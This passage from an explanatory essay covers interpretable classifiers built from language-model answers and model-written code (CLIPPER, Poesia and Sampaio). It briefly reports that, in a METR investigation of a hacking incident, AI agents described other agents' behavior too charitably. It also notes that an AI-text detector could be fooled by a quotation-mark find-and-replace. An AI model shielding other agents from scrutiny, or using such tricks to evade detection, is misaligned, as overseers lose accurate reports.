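When a question fails a check, the simplest repair is to make it more precise. If the model's answers differ from people's on whether a crushed box counts as a broken product, the question can be reworded to exclude packaging. The program then has to collect new answers and update the counts at the leaves. Preferably, it should also rebuild the branches below the question, because different reviews will now reach them.

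The new wording also needs to be tested on a new sample. If the shop tries ten wordings that are all 90% accurate and keeps the one that scores best on 100 labels, that wording may appear about 94% or 95% accurate by luck.

Benara and colleagues recommend choosing only questions that the model can answer accurately. Their work on brain activity suggests that using fewer questions need not reduce predictive accuracy much. For one listener, 29 of their 674 questions predicted activity slightly better than an older method with 985 features. But they chose those questions for their predictive value, and a question can predict well because the model's wrong answers to it are correlated with the class. Before building the tree, a shop that cares about its explanations should remove questions that the model answers inaccurately and accept some loss of predictive accuracy.

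### Allow "cannot tell" and ask more than once

Grari and colleagues group unclear cases with the "no" answers. A third answer, "cannot tell", would keep them separate. The program could then give these cases their own branch, follow both existing branches, or pass the text to a person.

How much this helps depends on whether the model abstains on the texts it is most likely to get wrong. In the earlier example, the model gets 2.5% of answers wrong on easy reviews and 40% wrong on the hard fifth. If it abstained on exactly the hard ones, the error rate for the rest would fall from 10% to 2.5%, and people would have to read 200 of every 1,000 reviews. If it abstained on a random fifth, people would read just as many, but the error rate would stay at 10%. The shop should report both how often the model abstains and its accuracy on the remaining reviews.

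Models differ in how often they use such an option. For most of the models Hasan and colleagues tested, less than 2% of answers were something other than a clear yes or no, but for a small DeepSeek model the figure was 61.5%.

Another remedy is to combine several answers. Benara and colleagues averaged the answers of two models, each with two prompts, and got a small improvement. Varying the model and the prompt makes more sense than asking one model the same question repeatedly, because it tends to repeat the same misreading. The main benefit for a reader may be the count, since "three of four answers were yes" shows that an answer is open to dispute, which a bare "yes" doesn't. This method requires four model calls at every node.

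### Replace the answerer with code

A language model can also write a program that answers the question, so the classifier can run without a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, took this approach in August 2026 when it investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) reports that the investigators had AI agents help write simple text patterns to classify messages. They preferred this to having the agents classify the messages directly, because the agents tended to describe other agents' behavior too charitably.

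In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had models write Python functions that turn a text or picture into a number, which decision trees then test. One of their two methods grows a tree in much the same way as ACT. It picks the leaf with the most errors, shows the model the path to that leaf and some examples, and asks for new functions that would separate the examples. The best version had an F1 score of 98.8 out of 100 at telling AI-written text from human writing, compared with 99.0 for the specialized detector Ghostbuster.

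Reading the functions also revealed a shortcut in the detector. One of the most influential functions measured the share of quotation marks that were curly instead of straight. People's texts usually had all of one kind, perhaps because of their device settings, while AI texts often mixed them. A find-and-replace might therefore fool the detector.

In another test, a classifier that separated land birds from water birds was right for every land bird pictured on land but only 84% of those pictured over water. This comparison works like the editing test, with the background as the edit. Here the code also shows the cause, since two of the three most influential functions for one misclassified bird checked for vegetation.

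These classifiers use up to 1,000 functions in a forest of 500 trees, too many to read like a short list of questions, so the researchers needed a separate tool to estimate which functions mattered for a prediction.

CLIPPER, the method of Kumar and colleagues, produces something much smaller. It shows a model up to 100 training examples at a time, mostly ones that earlier rules handle badly, and asks for one rule in Python. The program tests the rule on all the training data and, if it is good enough, gives it the weight

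weight = ½ ln(p / q),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of the weighted examples that the rule matches correctly and incorrectly (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). A rule with 9% correct and 1% incorrect matches gets a weight of 1.1. To classify a text, the program adds the weights of the matching rules to a default score. On tables of data with 2,000 training examples, the basic version kept about ten rules on average.

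The table shows error rates on text, in percent, after training on 750 examples. The word-based tree is the best of the standard methods the researchers tried.

| Texts | CLIPPER | Word-based tree |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Spam comments on YouTube | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Amazon review sentences | 19.2 | 29.1 |
| Yelp review sentences | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| IMDb review sentences | 24.8 | 37.2 |
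| Average | 14.8 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER also sorted customers' questions to a bank into five topics with an 8% error rate after 200 examples. Code evidently works well where a class has typical words or patterns. It does much worse on sentiment, which people can express in many ways. ACT's trees misclassified only about 5% of film reviews, but the code was tested on different texts. Code also did poorly at choosing which of 55 medical calculators to use based on a patient's notes, with at most 28.5% correct.

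Once the rules are written as code, they stay fixed, so the same text always gets the same answer. Anyone can rerun a disputed decision without trusting a company to keep an old model running, and rewording a question or replacing the model that answers it no longer matters. Learning the rules is still not repeatable, because the model may write different code each time.

Code can still differ from its description. One of CLIPPER's rules for extracting a patient's sex returns "Female" if the notes contain "woman", "female" or "girl", and otherwise gives no answer. Used alone, it would be wrong for a man whose notes mention that he has a baby girl. A reader can predict that mistake from the rule, which is seldom possible with a language model. On patients' notes, CLIPPER's best set of extraction rules was right for 96.1% of the values it returned and found 91.4% of the values it should have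 found.

A tree can use different kinds of tests at different nodes. Code can check whether a patient's temperature is above 38 °C, while a language model answers whether the patient describes coughing up blood. A text pattern that looks for "coughing up blood" would miss the patient who writes, "There was red on the tissue when I coughed."
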